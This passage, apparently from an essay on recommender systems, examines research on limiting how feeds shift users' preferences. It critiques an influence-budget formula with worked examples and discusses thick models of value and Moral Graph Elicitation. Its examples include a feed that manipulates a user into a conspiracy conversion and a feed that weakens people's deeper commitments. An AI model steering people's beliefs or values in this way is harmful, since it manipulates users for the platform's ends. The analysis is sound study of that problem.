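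Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d measures distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ.

Suppose Alice's taste for sport starts at −1 and would stay there under the baseline. Under the mere-exposure rule with γ = 0.1, one sports clip moves her 0.2 from the baseline, two move her 0.38 and three move her 0.54. If δ is 0.5, the system has to stop after two. Her taste then stays where it is, but the gap of 0.38 counts against the budget in every later round. If B is 3, she exceeds it in the ninth round, even though the system has shown her no more sport. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes much more than temporary ones, and could lead a system to undo a change that she likes.

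Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. It allows a sudden jump of 0.5 and forbids a drift of 0.6 over ten years. To limit speed, they would have to compare each gap with the one before it.

The formula can also miss influence because it compares average tastes. Under mere exposure, a softmax recommender with β = 2 is equally likely to push a user who starts at 0 towards 0.96 or −0.96. Her expected taste is still 0, so if she would have stayed at 0 under the baseline, the formula gives an influence of zero. Comparing the full probability distributions of her taste would fix this.

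Kanwal and Tran propose other constraints that cover some of what a cap misses. One prohibits the system from acting in ways expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This could rule out Bob's conversion while allowing Diana's exercise, if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer is honest. Another requires that the person's final self doesn't regret what happened. This constraint alone would allow Bob's conversion, so the others are needed to protect him.

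They also want to limit conflict between layers of preference, such as momentary urges, practical goals, identity and values. They hope a system will help people act in line with their deeper commitments. But a feed could also reduce the conflict by weakening those commitments until they no longer oppose the urges.

To apply these constraints, a platform has to estimate preferences and beliefs that it can't observe, using behaviour that the recommender can influence. It also has to predict how those preferences and beliefs would have developed under the baseline. The right baseline varies between systems. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor. They acknowledge that the baseline and the limits are value judgements, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

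### The values behind preferences

Edelman and colleagues think preferences contain too little information to determine which ones a recommender should serve. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her preference ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They propose *thick models of value*, which also represent why something matters to a person and how her values fit together.

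Klingefjord and co-authors developed *Moral Graph Elicitation*, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to when making it. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would pay attention to things like whether she had the opportunity to consult trusted mentors.

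Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a particular situation. These judgements form a graph, which the researchers used to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

A recommender could use similar interviews to find out what Alice values in a good evening. If she says she wants to learn skills she can share with friends, the platform has a better basis for choosing videos than her clicks. Both versions of Bob might say they want to know the truth, in which case their disagreement is largely about facts. A thick model can also treat a change as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, so the platform can distinguish moral growth from drift.

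It may not help Alice choose between sport and cooking, however, because both can be part of a good life and neither corrects an error in the other. The 89% figure is encouraging evidence for the method as a way to reach group decisions, but it doesn't show that the method can be used to tell whether a feed has changed one person for the better.

The platform would have to identify her values and her judgements about which changes make people wiser, but its feed and interview could influence both. Edelman and colleagues describe distinguishing genuine moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem, and thick models as still mostly theoretical.

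### Helping people without a theory

Friends, teachers and doctors often influence people's preferences, and few could say whether they are serving the preferences a person has now or the ones that person will have later. Carroll and colleagues observe that people can usually help others in ways they consider acceptable, even when it is unclear what would help most. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could do the same. Similarly, societies hold elections even though economists have proved that no method of combining different people's preferences satisfies every reasonable condition.

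A recommender could do some good without a correct objective. A platform could rule out preference changes that almost everyone would condemn, tell users how their feeds may affect them, and let them reverse the effects where possible, all without ranking every life a user could lead.

But human help works partly because of conditions that a feed often lacks. A friend who drags Bob to the opera can see whether he is miserable, and Bob can argue with her or refuse to go again. She also influences only a few people, so her mistakes don't spread far. A recommender applies one policy to millions of users, and Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressures will often conflict with their well-being. If a company profits when its feed makes Bob a believer, it has a reason to find his conversion acceptable, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it is.
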